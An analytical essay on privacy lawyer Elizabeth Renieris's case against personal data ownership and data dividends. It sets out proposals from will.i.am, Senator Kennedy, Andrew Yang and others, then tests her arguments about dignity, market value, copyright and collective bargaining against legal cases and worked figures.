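# Elizabeth Renieris's case against data ownership and data dividends

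## Renieris and the proposals she answered

Elizabeth Renieris is a data protection and privacy lawyer who argues against treating personal data as property. Personal data is information that relates to an identifiable person, whether the person provided it or a company observed or inferred it. Companies such as Facebook and Google earn most of their money from advertising that relies on such data. By 2019, some politicians, economists and technologists, and at least one pop musician, wanted people to own their data, sell it or receive a share of the profits. Renieris replied that ownership would leave people with less protection, because people lose control of what they sell. She wanted people to have inalienable rights instead, which they could not sell or sign away.

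Renieris came to the question of data ownership from the digital identity industry. In *Legal Frameworks for Humanity in the Digital Age*, Renieris (2019) said she was Global Policy Counsel at Evernym, a digital identity start-up, and had advised the European Commission and the UK Parliament on blockchain and data protection. This work put her close to the people she disagreed with, because Lucente (2020), in *Data as Property?*, places the #ownyourdata movement in the blockchain community. By 2020 she was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and in 2021 she became founding director of the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab. An undated speaker profile, SXSW London's *Elizabeth Renieris*, lists her as a senior research associate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, founder and chief executive of HACKYLAWYER, and expert-in-residence at the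 London AI Hub.

### Owning data and having rights over its use

A property right lets its holder control a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it, and a seller loses that right once the sale goes through. Data ownership is the proposal that people hold such a right in their personal data, usually including the right to sell it. Renieris instead favoured a fundamental-rights framework, in which the law gives people lasting rights over how others use information about them, whoever holds it.

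Suppose a woman sells a company a year of her phone's location records for $20. If the records are ordinary property, she no longer owns them after the sale, so she can't object as their owner if the company resells them or matches them with other records to work out where she sleeps and which clinic she visits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, a company holding the same records must keep to the purposes it stated, and she can still ask to see them, correct them or object to their use.

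Privacy International, a campaign group, made the same comparison in early 2019 in its response to an article by the musician will.i.am. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Data rights > data ownership?* (2019), the group argued that people keep their data rights after sharing the data, and that these rights also cover data that others collect without their knowledge and the conclusions drawn from it. In the example, the woman sold a list of places and times, but she could not have sold the inference about the clinic because she never had it.

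Ownership can be limited, however. In *Privacy as Property?*, Solove considers letting a company own the data while the consumer keeps certain rights in it, much as the owner of a historic building must follow preservation rules. He treats such limits as exceptions to the normal rules of ownership, and thinks the law would need a great many of them before property protected consumers reasonably well. An owner can also license data and keep the title, as in several of the proposals. Ownership therefore differs most from rights when the data is sold outright.

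### Sale, marketplace and dividend

The proposals of 2019 and 2020 fall into three designs: individual ownership with sale, a personal-data marketplace, and a data dividend. A marketplace is a platform where people offer their data for sale. A data dividend is a payment to people out of the money companies make from data, and it comes in two quite different versions.

| Design | Who pays | Who receives the money | What the person gives up |
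|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ownership with sale | The company that buys the data | The person who sells it | Ownership, and with it control over later uses |
| Personal-data marketplace | Any buyer on the platform, at the market price | The owner of the data that the buyer uses | Control over the uses the buyer has paid for |
| Dividend negotiated for members | Companies that reach a deal with the members' agent | Members who stay in the deal | The power to refuse the uses the deal covers |
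| Dividend from a charge on companies | Companies, through a tax or levy | Residents or citizens generally | Nothing, since no one trades any data |

Under a negotiated dividend, a company pays because the members could otherwise withhold their data, and a member who wants the payment has to permit its use. Under a charge, the state collects the money because the company is earning it, and a resident who refuses all tracking could receive the same cheque as one who refuses none. A dividend funded this way does not require a property right in data, although politicians have often argued for it in terms of ownership.

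### What the proponents asked for

Will.i.am argued in *We need to own our data as a human right*, published in The Economist in early 2019, that data should count as a human right, like access to water. In the same paragraph he wrote that it "should be treated like property" and that people deserved fair compensation for it. His model was copyright. He owns his lyrics and instrumental tracks and earns from them, and he saw no reason to treat his data differently when it helps companies he called "data monarchs" make billions. He also wanted plain explanations of who could use his camera, microphone and photos, and he praised the GDPR. The arrangement he describes at the end of the essay sounds more like a licence than a sale, because entrepreneurs would use his data with his consent while he continued to own it.

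Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, also included a licence in the bill he introduced on 14 March 2019. Under the U.S. Senate's *Own Your Own Data Act* (2019), each individual "owns and has an exclusive property right" in the data they generate on the internet. Social media companies would have to display one icon for obtaining a copy of that data, with any analysis the company had made of it, and another for exporting it. Anyone opening an account would have to license the data to the company, through an agreement in plain language of no more than 500 words, and could cancel the licence immediately by clicking a third icon. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the act. The heading describes a bill "to prohibit the collection of data", but no provision prohibits this. The bill also sets no price, requires no payment, and has no clause on what a company must do with the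 data it already holds after a user cancels.

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination, came closest to a working scheme for paying people for their data. His campaign site carried a policy called "Data as a Property Right", which Kevin Chen (2019) cites, and he called data "our property" in a televised debate. The Disruptive Competition Project, which speaks for the technology industry and also rejected data ownership, criticized that line in *Self-Own*. In June 2020, Yang announced the Data Dividend Project, a public-benefit corporation that would bargain with companies for its members, in *Make tech companies pay you for your data* (Yang, 2020).

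The plan relied on the California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020. The law lets Californians find out what data a company holds on them, refuse its sale, have it deleted, and appoint an "authorized agent" to do these things for them. Yang wanted hundreds of thousands of people to appoint the project as their agent. He reasoned that if one agent could refuse sales and demand deletion for all of them, a company would have to respect those rights, pay, or risk losing data its business depends on. InsideHook's *Andrew Yang Argues Tech Companies Should Pay You For Your Data* quotes the project's website as promising that members could opt out of any deal the project proposed. The Living Library's *The Data Dividend Project* reproduces the project's description of itself, which declares that "our data is our property" and calls the Californian rights "unalienable". The statute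 gave people those rights, which were the source of the project's bargaining power, but it did not make them owners of their data.

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had already used the phrase "data dividend" in his State of the State address on 12 February 2019, which EFF, the digital rights group, quotes at length. He said Californians should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" and that he had asked his staff to develop a proposal. KQED reported that he gave no hint whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else, so his dividend could have taken either of the two forms. Fortune (2019) grouped the idea with other politicians' calls for higher taxes on the wealthy.

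Economists and technologists favoured comparing payments for data to wages. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had proposed in 2013 that companies make very small payments to people for the information they supply. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, and the law professor Eric Posner took up the idea of data as labour in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*. An extract from The Economist in Slashdot's *What if People Were Paid For Their Data?* draws a parallel with the history of labour, in which workers mostly went without proper pay, and wages took decades to reach a liveable level even after workers were free to sell their labour. A wage differs in principle from a sale because a worker earns for as long as the work continues, but Lucente doubts that the difference is deep. He notes that both arrangements rely on contracts and that a little legal engineering turns labour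 into capital. Tisne, in *It's time for a Bill of Data Rights*, likewise counts Posner, Weyl and Lanier among those who treat data as a possession.

Other campaigners based their plans on blockchain. The #My31 campaign, run by the company Hu-manity.co, presented legal ownership of one's data as a 31st human right, to follow the thirty articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the spring of 2020 Murat Sönmez, a managing director of the World Economic Forum, proposed a blockchain-based marketplace for personal data and suggested that it could speed up the detection of COVID-19 cases. He imagined the value of data being "defined by a commodity exchange", as with oil, with a price for each use and payment to the owners at the moment of use. His words are quoted here from *You Really Don't Want to Sell Your Data* (Slate, 2020), in which Renieris and two co-authors criticized his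 proposal.

### What became of the proposals

The Own Your Own Data Act died in committee. LegiScan's *Own Your Own Data Act* (2019) shows that it had one sponsor and was referred to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The Senate Banking Committee held a separate hearing on data ownership on 24 October 2019, to examine whether owning personal data would improve people's privacy and control (*Data Ownership*, 2019).

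Newsom's speech prompted a group of scholars and practitioners to form the California Data Dividends Working Group, which had no official standing. Their plan, the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works*, treats data as a collective good rather than as individual property. It is not clear that Newsom's own request, Yang's project or Hu-manity.co ever led to a payment. Weyl's thinking continued in the idea of data coalitions. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes an imaginary law, passed in 2021, that requires large companies to negotiate with such coalitions before using data about their members. Will.i.am has kept to his position. In 2025 he predicted that banks would one day store people's data, as TheCable reported, and at another event he argued that individuals should own both their data and their AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *When Code and Creativity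 Collide*.

In 2026 the idea of a dividend returned to American politics, this time with AI companies paying for it. Early in June, Elaine Chen (2026), in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*, reported that senior officials were considering government stakes in leading AI companies, with the proceeds going to the public. Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill for a sovereign wealth fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a tax that would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the plan would give the public a 50% stake in the largest companies, create a fund of about $7 trillion and pay an initial annual dividend of 5%. That comes to $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per person.

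Nobody sells data under these plans, so they belong with the dividend funded by a charge on companies. The older argument still appears in the speeches, though. James Talarico, a Senate nominee in Texas, told a crowd in Arlington that if companies use "our collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center*).

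### Where Renieris made her argument

She made most of her interventions between March 2019 and the summer of 2020. Several of these dates come from the Berkman Klein Center's list of her essays and interviews.

- **March 2019:** *Legal Frameworks for Humanity in the Digital Age*, a short paper for Rebooting Web of Trust, a workshop on digital identity.
- **31 March 2020:** an interview with Digital Privacy News on why data ownership is, in the words of the Berkman Klein Center (2020), "dangerous".
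- **7 April 2020:** the Slate essay, written with the lawyer Ravi Naik and the historian Jonnie Penn, whom the Berkman Klein Center's *You Really Don't Want to Sell Your Data* (2020) credits as co-authors.
- **24 June 2020:** an episode of Our Data, a Stanford Law School podcast, on the pitfalls of ownership and the future of data governance. The notice for it is the Berkman Klein Center's *Moral Data Markets* (2020).
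- **Late July 2020:** a panel at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. The hosts' account is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ownership or rights* (2020).
- **2023:** the book *Beyond Data*, from MIT Press. The summary in MIT Learn's *Beyond Data* (2023) puts data ownership alongside data protection, privacy and security as approaches that have failed to protect people.

The claims in the Slate essay belong to all three of its authors. The account of the RightsCon panel mixes remarks by five speakers with the institute's own commentary, and only some of the remarks are Renieris's.

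Renieris named only some of the people who backed data ownership or data dividends. In the 2019 paper she answered will.i.am and referred to the rest as "many loud voices". The Slate essay names Sönmez, Yang, Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had tweeted that people should own their data, and it mentions a Change.org petition with hundreds of thousands of signatures. Newsom, Lanier and Weyl appear in neither text. The Ada Lovelace Institute, not Renieris, listed the Own Your Own Data Act, #My31 and the Data Dividend Project when it introduced the panel.

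The term "data dividend" does not occur in the 2019 paper or the Slate essay, and a web search for her name and the term found no text in which she discusses it. In April 2020, she and her co-authors criticised Yang's call for people to own their data, eleven weeks before he announced the Data Dividend Project in his newspaper article. Her objections to selling data bear fairly directly on a scheme like his, in which people trade permission for money. Applying them to a tax would require a further argument, which she did not make in either text.

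## Why she says personal data cannot be treated as property

Renieris set out her view of what data is in the short 2019 paper, written for the eighth Web of Trust workshop, in Barcelona, and added to it at the RightsCon panel in 2020. She did not make a formal argument in either, but her points fit together. She explains why data seems like a commodity, then argues that no single body of law can fit it and that nobody can separate it from the person it describes. She also says that a thing can have value without being for sale, and that copyright is a poor model.

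### Why data looks like a commodity

Renieris gives three reasons why people want to treat personal data as property. All of it consists of the same bits and bytes, so one data point looks much like another. The word "data" comes from the Latin verb for "to give", which suggests something that passes from one person to another. Data also becomes "money-like" once digitised, and she thinks this may be why people call it the new oil or the new currency.

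She uses the word's origin to explain a mistake, so it matters little that the origin proves nothing about the law. Her remark about bits is more useful. Traders call a good a commodity when one unit can replace another, as with barrels of the same grade of oil. Bits are interchangeable in this way, but records are not, since a hospital that needs one patient's blood type can't use another patient's record. The likeness to money is weaker than she suggests, because a digital coin works as money only if its holder can't spend a copy of it, and anyone can copy an ordinary file. *Data Objects New Things or No Thing More Than Ignis Fatuus* (2024) points out that cryptoassets have value as entries in a ledger, not as files.

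### What data represents

The main objection in the 2019 paper is that data is "a mere representation of other things", such as property, money or speech. The law has separate rules for each of these, so Renieris concludes that data cannot fall under a single framework. A data point's meaning also depends on context. A heart rate of 150 is normal on a treadmill but alarming in a hospital bed, where the person also has a patient's rights. Treating both readings as property ignores this difference and makes the person a potential seller of each.

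Renieris uses money and speech as her example. Financial regulation mostly restricts and controls, while speech law starts from a presumption of freedom. The two could stay separate as long as people paid in cash and talked face to face. Now payments leave digital records and companies track what people do and say, so money and speech both end up as data. She warns that regulators may censor people if they ignore the expressive side of digital money, and may reduce people's bargaining or purchasing power if they ignore the economic side of digital speech.

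Suppose a man pays online for a subscription to an opposition newspaper. The payment record also shows what he reads. If a regulator makes banks block payments to the paper, it restricts his reading through a financial rule. Conversely, if a woman sells her pottery through posts on a social network, a rule that makes the network delete her account for something she said also takes away her income.

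The example shows that one record can fall under two bodies of law, but it does not rule out property law as one of them. The law often applies several sets of rules to the same object. The recipient of a letter owns the paper, the writer keeps the copyright, and a third person may sue over its contents. Renieris's objection therefore works against anyone who wants property law alone to govern data. Will.i.am did not want this, since he praised the GDPR in the same essay.

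### Whether data can be separated from the person

She went further at RightsCon, calling personal data "physically and conceptually inseparable from ourselves" and "not even capable of being transferred to others", as quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute. The 2019 paper had already called it an extension of our identity and warned that the way we treat data "will become the way we treat our humanity". On this view, a market in personal data treats people as goods.

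This fits awkwardly with her claim that data merely represents other things. A portrait represents its sitter but can still belong to a stranger. She would probably answer that companies use the record to act on the person. In a March 2020 remark quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, she warned that there would be no "effective pushback" in law while people thought about data conventionally and overlooked its use in monitoring them. In a 2023 Singularity interview, *How Data Distracts Us From Human Rights*, she said that data seems neutral and detached, a "thing over there in a database", and so looks less risky than it is.

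In that interview, she also described how her college classmate Mark Zuckerberg scraped photographs of women from the websites of student houses and set up a site where people rated their attractiveness. She remembered the indignity, and later, as a privacy lawyer, felt that the usual ways of talking about online harm did not capture it. Ownership would not capture it well either, since paying the women for their photographs would hardly have put things right.

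Taken literally, though, the claim that data cannot be transferred is false, since companies copy and sell personal data every day. But a person who sells her data remains connected to it, because the records still describe her and can still hurt her. Schneier (2021), in *The Problem with Treating Data as a Commodity*, quotes a more careful version of this point from a Brookings paper, which says that people have an "abiding interest" in their personal information even if they choose to "sell" it. That interest may be a good reason for the law to forbid or limit such sales, and Renieris's claim makes sense only as a claim about what the law should allow.

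The inseparability of personal data from the person is not enough to show that it cannot be treated as property. Workers cannot detach their labour from their bodies, yet they lawfully sell it by the hour, and athletes license their faces to advertisers. The law limits these deals. No one can sell herself into slavery, and an employee can resign. Inseparability therefore seems to count much more against a permanent and total transfer than against a paid permission that the person can withdraw. Kidneys are also a problem for her argument, because they can be removed and given away, but almost every country forbids their sale.

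On the same panel, Brittany Kaiser, co-founder of the Own Your Data Foundation, proposed a form of paid permission. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, she compared data to a rental property, where the tenant agrees to terms in advance, pays, and owes damages for breaking them. *A vision for global privacy bridges* (2020) likewise proposes a market in which companies can buy only rights to use personal information. Most of the experts interviewed for it advised distinguishing "ownership", a word people find easy to grasp, from "property" in the legal sense.

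A landlord gets the flat back when a tenant leaves, but a person who licenses her data usually gains nothing when the company returns the file, because she had a copy all along and the company may already have learned what it wanted to know. Her protection then depends on continuing duties about use, which are close to what Renieris wanted. Ignacio Cofone argues in *Beyond Data Ownership* that proposals for data ownership are really about transfer. They would require the person's consent before anyone could take her data, whatever kind of right she has in it.

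Solove gives a better reason for restricting sales than inseparability. People give out information in small pieces that seem harmless individually, and companies combine them into something far more revealing. A seller can't know about these later uses, so she can't judge what she is giving up. He also says that the value of much personal information has nothing to do with intimacy or selfhood. A Social Security number reveals almost nothing about its holder's character, but a thief can use it for fraud. Solove's argument supports Renieris's conclusion without her premise about identity, and it covers records that nobody would describe as part of the self.

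### Value without a market

Renieris also distinguished between recognising that something has value and turning it into a commodity, using clean air and clean water as examples. Economists can estimate the value of cleaner air, for instance from the higher prices of houses away from heavy traffic, and governments can use the estimate even though nobody sells the air. The Ada Lovelace Institute summarises her as saying that "we have no non-market valuation" for these things. The wording is probably a mistake, because her argument requires that they can be valued without a market.

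Water is a weak example, because utilities charge for it and shops sell it in bottles. Will.i.am had also used it, to argue for ownership. Votes would have been a better example. A vote is valuable to a candidate, but the law forbids voters to sell it. So even though companies earn billions from personal data, it doesn't follow that people should be able to sell theirs. But the comparison doesn't settle whether data is more like a vote or an hour's work, and for that Renieris has to return to her argument about dignity.

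An Illinois case, *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), shows what can go wrong when a court considers only how much personal data is worth. Cardholders sued American Express for selling their names to merchants. The court rejected the claim because a single name had little value until the company put it on a list, so the cardholders had lost nothing of value. Solove thinks the court missed the harm, which was that the company was using and selling people's data and they were powerless to stop it.

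### The comparison with copyright

Supporters of data ownership sometimes argue that property rights are easier to enforce than data rights, and will.i.am used copyright as his model. Renieris replied on the panel that copyright is already difficult and expensive to enforce online. The Ada Lovelace Institute's report adds that a similar approach to personal data would raise complexity to "unworkable levels", but it is unclear whether this conclusion is Renieris's or the Institute's.

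Cost alone is a weak objection. Regulators who enforce data protection law face the same easy copying, and widespread piracy has not led governments to abolish copyright. The differences between copyright and a property right in personal data make a stronger objection. A song usually has a few authors and a recognisable beginning and end, whereas a right in personal data would have billions of holders, each with a claim to countless small records, and many records would have more than one claimant. Solove imagines Jack selling Jill a copy of *War and Peace*. The sale is a fact about both of them, and neither has an obviously better claim to own it.

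Copyright also lets anyone use facts, and much personal data consists of facts. If Jill owned the fact of her purchase, she could forbid Jack to mention it. The law professor Eugene Volokh called this a "right to have the government stop you from speaking about me", a phrase Grimmelmann and Mulligan quote in *Data Property*. This problem is more serious than enforcement costs, and it is related to Renieris's own concern for speech. A rights-based law has the same problem when someone demands that a true statement be deleted.

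### The case for owning data that a person holds

Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, accept that most American and European legal scholars have rejected data ownership. They think those scholars discussed data too abstractly, as if it meant all information everywhere. Their claim covers only "user-held" data, which a person has gathered in what they call a personal data enclave, either a private cloud account or an application on her own device.

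They argue that Western property law, following Roman law, has three requirements for an asset, and that data in an enclave meets them all:

- **A defined thing.** The asset is whatever the enclave contains at a given time, and nothing outside it.
- **Exclusive control.** Only the user has the keys, and no one else has the same combination of records from Google, Amazon, her fitness tracker and her doctor.
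- **Value to the holder.** People regard their data as valuable and don't want others to leak or misuse it.

*Ownership of User-Held Data*, an earlier article by Jurcys, Donewald and colleagues, listed free alienability, the freedom to sell or transfer something, as a requirement where the later article lists exclusive control. The earlier article also argued that property rights in user-held data would bring people greater economic benefits than their rights under the GDPR.

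Treating the asset as a particular set of copies answers two of Renieris's objections well. A court can decide who owns the copies without first deciding whether their contents represent money, speech or health. The owner also has no claim to copies elsewhere, and so doesn't have to pursue them across the internet as a record label does.

The proposal is a much weaker answer to her argument about dignity, because meeting the three requirements shows only that the law could treat this data as property, not that it should. Jurcys and colleagues themselves say there is no need to create ownership in things that society considers contrary to its values, such as slaves. Renieris can accept all three requirements and say that personal data falls under the same exception, but she would then have to explain why paid work does not.

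Both sides start from the close connection between data and the person. The AI twin in the title of the 2026 article is a digital replica that imitates a person's knowledge, voice and behaviour. Jurcys and his co-authors call such replicas "intimate extensions of the individual" and conclude that the individual should own them, while Renieris calls personal data an extension of our identity and concludes that no one should treat it as property. Closeness to the person is a reason to keep other people from controlling the data, but it does not determine whether that person may sell it.

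The enclave also has a practical limit. In the authors' example, the user fills it by exercising her right to obtain copies of her data from Google, Facebook and Amazon, which keep theirs. Her ownership therefore depends on data protection law first getting her those copies, and it does not extend to the companies' copies, which will.i.am was complaining about. *Beyond Provenance* (2026) reports a related objection that platforms in practice hold the memory AI systems build up about their users, because most people lack the technical means and the habits to keep it themselves.

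### Property in copies

Grimmelmann and Mulligan, both law professors, defend a narrower kind of property. They begin with Kyle Goodwin, a sports videographer who kept backup copies of his footage on the file-sharing site MegaUpload. In January 2012, American authorities had the site's servers disconnected in a copyright case. Goodwin's hard drive had crashed around the same time, so he could not access his videos. His copyright did not help, because copyright lets authors stop others from copying a work but does not give them a right of access to a stored file.

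Grimmelmann and Mulligan would give a property right to whoever controls a particular copy of some data. The holder could sue someone who deleted, altered or blocked access to that copy, or took data from it without permission, but could not stop anyone from using another copy. They say that people would gain no new claim against companies that hold information about them, and that the scheme would work equally well in a country with strong privacy law or none.

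Courts and legislatures have moved hesitantly in this direction. New York's highest court held in 2007 that a person can sue for the wrongful taking of purely electronic records, while courts in Tennessee and Georgia have rejected such claims. Two federal decisions in California in 2012, one in a suit against LinkedIn, found no property interest in personal data, according to New York Law Journal's *You Are the Product But Do You Own the Data* (2025). In *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement*, Newman and Smith (2024) would allow a claim only when the holder has lost all access, since someone whose data has merely been copied can still use it. They warn that a broader definition of possession could indirectly create intellectual property.

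British law now recognises some digital property, but one test is whether it is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use prevents another's. *The Property Law of Crypto Tokens* (2023) lists this among the conditions that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed for a new category of property. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds the same test in Scotland's Digital Assets Act of 2026. A crypto token can pass this test, but a person's date of birth cannot because any number of companies can hold and use it at once.

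A property right in copies of data avoids Renieris's objection about context because the right does not depend on what the data means. It also avoids most of her objection about copyright because it creates no monopoly over information. It does not challenge her arguments about dignity or about value and sale. The two positions are compatible, but property in copies would not necessarily give people ownership of data about themselves. If a phone company holds a woman's location records on its own servers, the company owns those copies. She could object to how the company uses them only if she had a separate right, of the kind Renieris favours.

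## What she says would happen if people were paid for their data

In their April 2020 Slate essay, Renieris, Ravi Naik and Jonnie Penn expected that if people were paid for their data, they would get very little for it. They also expected that privacy would become a luxury, sellers would lose their later claims, and the largest companies would keep their power. They accepted that payment might have "a limited role", but opposed making it the main way of governing data.

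As evidence, they gave three offers that technology companies had already made. Amazon offered $25 in gift cards to people who let it scan their bodies in 3D. Facebook paid teenagers $20 a month to install a virtual private network, a program that carries a phone's internet traffic, and so gained total access to their phones. It later offered people $5 for recordings of their voices. People could accept these offers without a property right in their data, because companies can already pay for permission. The examples are therefore much better evidence about the effects of payment than about the effects of a new ownership law.

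### How much people would receive

The Slate article calls personal data "effectively worthless on its own in the market". The economist Savona likewise argues in *Data value and data governance* (2026) that one person's data has value only once someone combines it with other people's. Cofone argues in *Beyond Data Ownership* that the inferences a company draws from the combined data are worth more than the separate pieces, and the seller gets nothing for those inferences.

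The authors' own examples fit this claim poorly. A teenager paid $20 a month would make $240 a year, so the data isn't worthless. But Facebook was buying continuous access to nearly everything on a phone, and an advertiser would pay far less for a single fact such as the teenager's age. The price seems to depend on how much of a person's life the buyer can see, so anyone who wants a decent payment has to reveal a lot.

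Brittany Kaiser, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica who helped expose its misuse of Facebook data, was much more optimistic on the RightsCon panel. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, she argued that income from data could let everyone with a device feed their family every day. She cited a figure of $17 a quarter for each Facebook user, which she attributed to Mark Zuckerberg, and compared it with the incomes of the 2 billion people who live on less than $2 a day.

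A payment of $17 a quarter comes to about 19 cents a day, or 9% of an income of $2 a day. A very poor family would notice the money but could not live on it. Kaiser pointed out that the figure covers only what people create on Facebook. Even so, about eleven companies would have to pay the same amount to double the family's income.

Users would not get the whole $17 either. It seems to be Facebook's revenue per user, and a company that handed over all its revenue could not pay its staff or run its servers. In O'Neill's interview *After Cambridge Analytica, Brittany Kaiser has a solution for personal data privacy*, Kaiser imagined owning 20% of Facebook's data about her and receiving 20% of the revenue from it. A 20% share of the $17 would be $3.40 a quarter, or less than 4 cents a day.

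The sums that came up in the essay and on the panel measure quite different things:

| Amount | What it measures | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| $25, once | Amazon's offer for a 3D body scan | The person, in gift cards |
| $20 a month | Facebook's payment for access to a teenager's phone | The person |
| $5, once | Facebook's offer for voice recordings | The person |
| $0.75, once | The price Cambridge Analytica paid for a US voter's profile | The supplier of the profiles |
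| $17 a quarter | Kaiser's figure for the data of one Facebook user | Facebook |
| $7, period not stated | Average revenue per user in Uganda | Platforms such as Facebook and Google |

The Ugandan figure came from Daniel Mwesigwa, a technology policy researcher on the panel, and it weakens Kaiser's case the most. Advertisers generally pay less to reach people who have less to spend, so payments based on revenue would be smallest in the countries where she hopes they would end hunger. The full $7 comes to about 8 cents a day if it covers a quarter, or 2 cents if it covers a year.

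Streamr, a blockchain company, promotes "Data Unions" that sell their members' data for them, so it has an interest in how much personal data is worth. It estimates that one person's records from a credit card, Netflix, Spotify, Google and a few other services are together worth hundreds of dollars a year, but it cites no sale at that price.

### Who would sell, and what they would lose

The Slate authors do not explain why privacy would become a luxury, but presumably it is because a fixed sum matters more to someone with little money. A person behind on rent may feel unable to turn down $20 a month that a surgeon wouldn't miss. The authors also expected people to give up sensitive health data for a payment now and face harmful uses of it later. Martin Tisné, managing director of Luminate, said on the panel that the people whose data is worth least are likely to suffer most.

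Streamr replies that people tend to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect, so owners would demand higher prices. It also thinks a price would make people think more carefully, and expects that most would do so if an advertising agency offered them $20 a month to listen to their conversations. Facebook's scheme was similar and paid the same amount, and some teenagers accepted. Without knowing how many refused, we can't tell whether Streamr's prediction would have been right.

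The authors also predict that payment "unfairly extinguishes our future rights and interests", but that depends on people selling their data outright. Under Kaiser's model they would rent it out instead, and in the interview with O'Neill she suggested licences of six months or a year. Kaiser trained as a human rights lawyer and found human rights hard to uphold in court. She prefers property rights because she thinks owners will win compensation if someone damages their property.

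She may be too confident about this. If a court measures the owner's loss by the market price of the data, it could award the owner 75 cents. The cardholders who sued American Express lost on similar reasoning.

Cofone also objects that a company that has bought data has little reason to prevent harm to the people the data describes, even when the seller understands the deal and gets a fair price. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that someone takes more risk because another person would bear the harm.

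Suppose better encryption would cost a company $1 per customer and save each customer an average of $5 in losses from identity theft. The company has already paid for the data, so it would get nothing back for its dollar. A customer who foresaw the danger could demand $5 more at the start, but the company would owe that money whether or not it encrypted the data, so the higher price would give it no reason to encrypt. Regulation might force it to, or it might do so to protect its reputation.

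Cofone's example is Grindr, a dating app whose users had accepted its privacy policy. Grindr passed on their information, including sexual orientation and HIV status. In January 2021 it faced a fine of 10% of its global turnover from Norway's data protection authority over how it obtained consent for this. The company profited from sharing the data while its users bore the risk.

He would make companies pay for the harm they cause, which would give the company in the example a good reason to spend the dollar. Kaiser also wants more than consent and a price, and told O'Neill that executives should face criminal liability if their negligence leads to a breach. Cofone's objection therefore defeats a scheme in which the sale is people's only protection, but not Kaiser's.

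### Who owns a list of contacts

The Slate essay, published early in the COVID-19 pandemic, applied the idea of data ownership to contact tracing, in which health workers find and warn people who have been near an infected person. It asked whether someone should have the right to sell your contact information to Facebook without your consent, and whether that person should be able to withhold it from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency.

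Suppose Ana tests positive, and her phone holds a list of the ten people she met that week. If she alone owns the list, she can sell it to Facebook, and the ten have no say even though it shows where they were and that they may be infected. She can also refuse to give it to the CDC, and then nobody warns them.

Suppose the ten own the list together, and each must agree before anyone uses it. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Letting each person remove only their own entry would work better, but on average one of the ten would still get no warning and might infect others.

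So one owner can expose everyone else on the list, and having many owners can block a use that would help them all. Savona discusses the second problem as the "tragedy of the anti-commons", in which a resource is underused because too many people can refuse. One remedy she considers is bundling the owners' rights so that a single body can negotiate over them.

Streamr compares personal data to a novel. An author who arranges enough words owns the book, though not the individual words, and Streamr argues that a person's linked records similarly form a stream unique to that person. This may help a court decide who owns the stream, but it doesn't help Ana's contacts, who are harmed by what the list reveals, no matter who arranged it. Streamr concedes that ownership doesn't directly address data that others collect about a person, for instance with street cameras, and leaves this to privacy law.

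The contact-tracing case is a weaker argument against letting owners withhold data than against letting them sell it. Governments can already force owners to sell land, and a law could similarly let them obtain contact lists in an epidemic. Privacy laws based on consent need similar exceptions. Ana's sale to Facebook is harder for supporters of ownership to answer, because the only way to stop it is to give the ten people rights over data they do not own.

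### Divide and conquer

At RightsCon, Renieris called the promotion of individual data ownership a divide-and-conquer strategy. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, she argued that people who focus on their own gains lose sight of their bargaining power against large companies.

Suppose a company wants the shopping records of 10,000 people, and a million people have suitable ones. The company can easily replace anyone who holds out for more money, so the price falls towards what the 10,000 people most willing to sell will accept. It can then use their records to predict what the people who refused are likely to buy.

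Cofone's point that data ownership is really about transfer supports Renieris here. He relies on a standard distinction in legal theory between three rules for transferring a right:

- **Property rule:** the right changes hands only if its holder consents, at a price the two sides agree.
- **Liability rule:** someone may take the right without consent but must pay compensation, which a court sets.
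- **Inalienability rule:** nobody can transfer the right, and the law undoes any attempt.

Most ownership proposals ask for a property rule, which would require people's consent to use their data. But people already consent whenever they accept the terms of a website or app. They can't negotiate those terms, and they often can't do without the service. Paying them a few dollars to accept would give them no more choice than they have now.

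This is a better argument than the Slate article's assertion that technology companies "would love nothing more" than for people to own and sell their data. The article quotes no company that wanted this, and the industry's own Disruptive Competition Project opposed data ownership. The word "strategy" suggests that somebody planned to divide people, but the account of the panel gives no evidence of a plan. Renieris's claim is easier to defend if she means only that individual sales would divide people.

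Streamr reasonably replies that people need not sell their data alone. Its Data Unions would bargain for their members as labour unions do, and Yang's Data Dividend Project relied on the same idea. Renieris's objection is much weaker against such groups. But Streamr also says that a union doesn't need everyone to join, because buyers can get reliable information from a sample. This undermines its reply, because a strike works when the employer can't easily replace the strikers, and a buyer who needs only a sample can go to a rival union.

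### A charge on companies

A dividend that a government funds by charging companies avoids much of this, because people aren't selling their data. *Laws and Taxes and Big Tech, Oh My* (2021) argues for a federal excise tax on targeted advertisements that use personally identifiable data. A government could introduce such a tax and divide the proceeds equally among its residents.

The worry that poorer people would sell first would no longer apply, because people would be paid whether or not they allowed tracking. Residents would sign nothing, so they would keep the right to bring claims later. Ana would gain no new right to sell or withhold her list of contacts. The price of one person's data would no longer matter, although the total raised still would. By Kaiser's figure, a 10% tax would raise $1.70 per user each quarter, or $6.80 a year.

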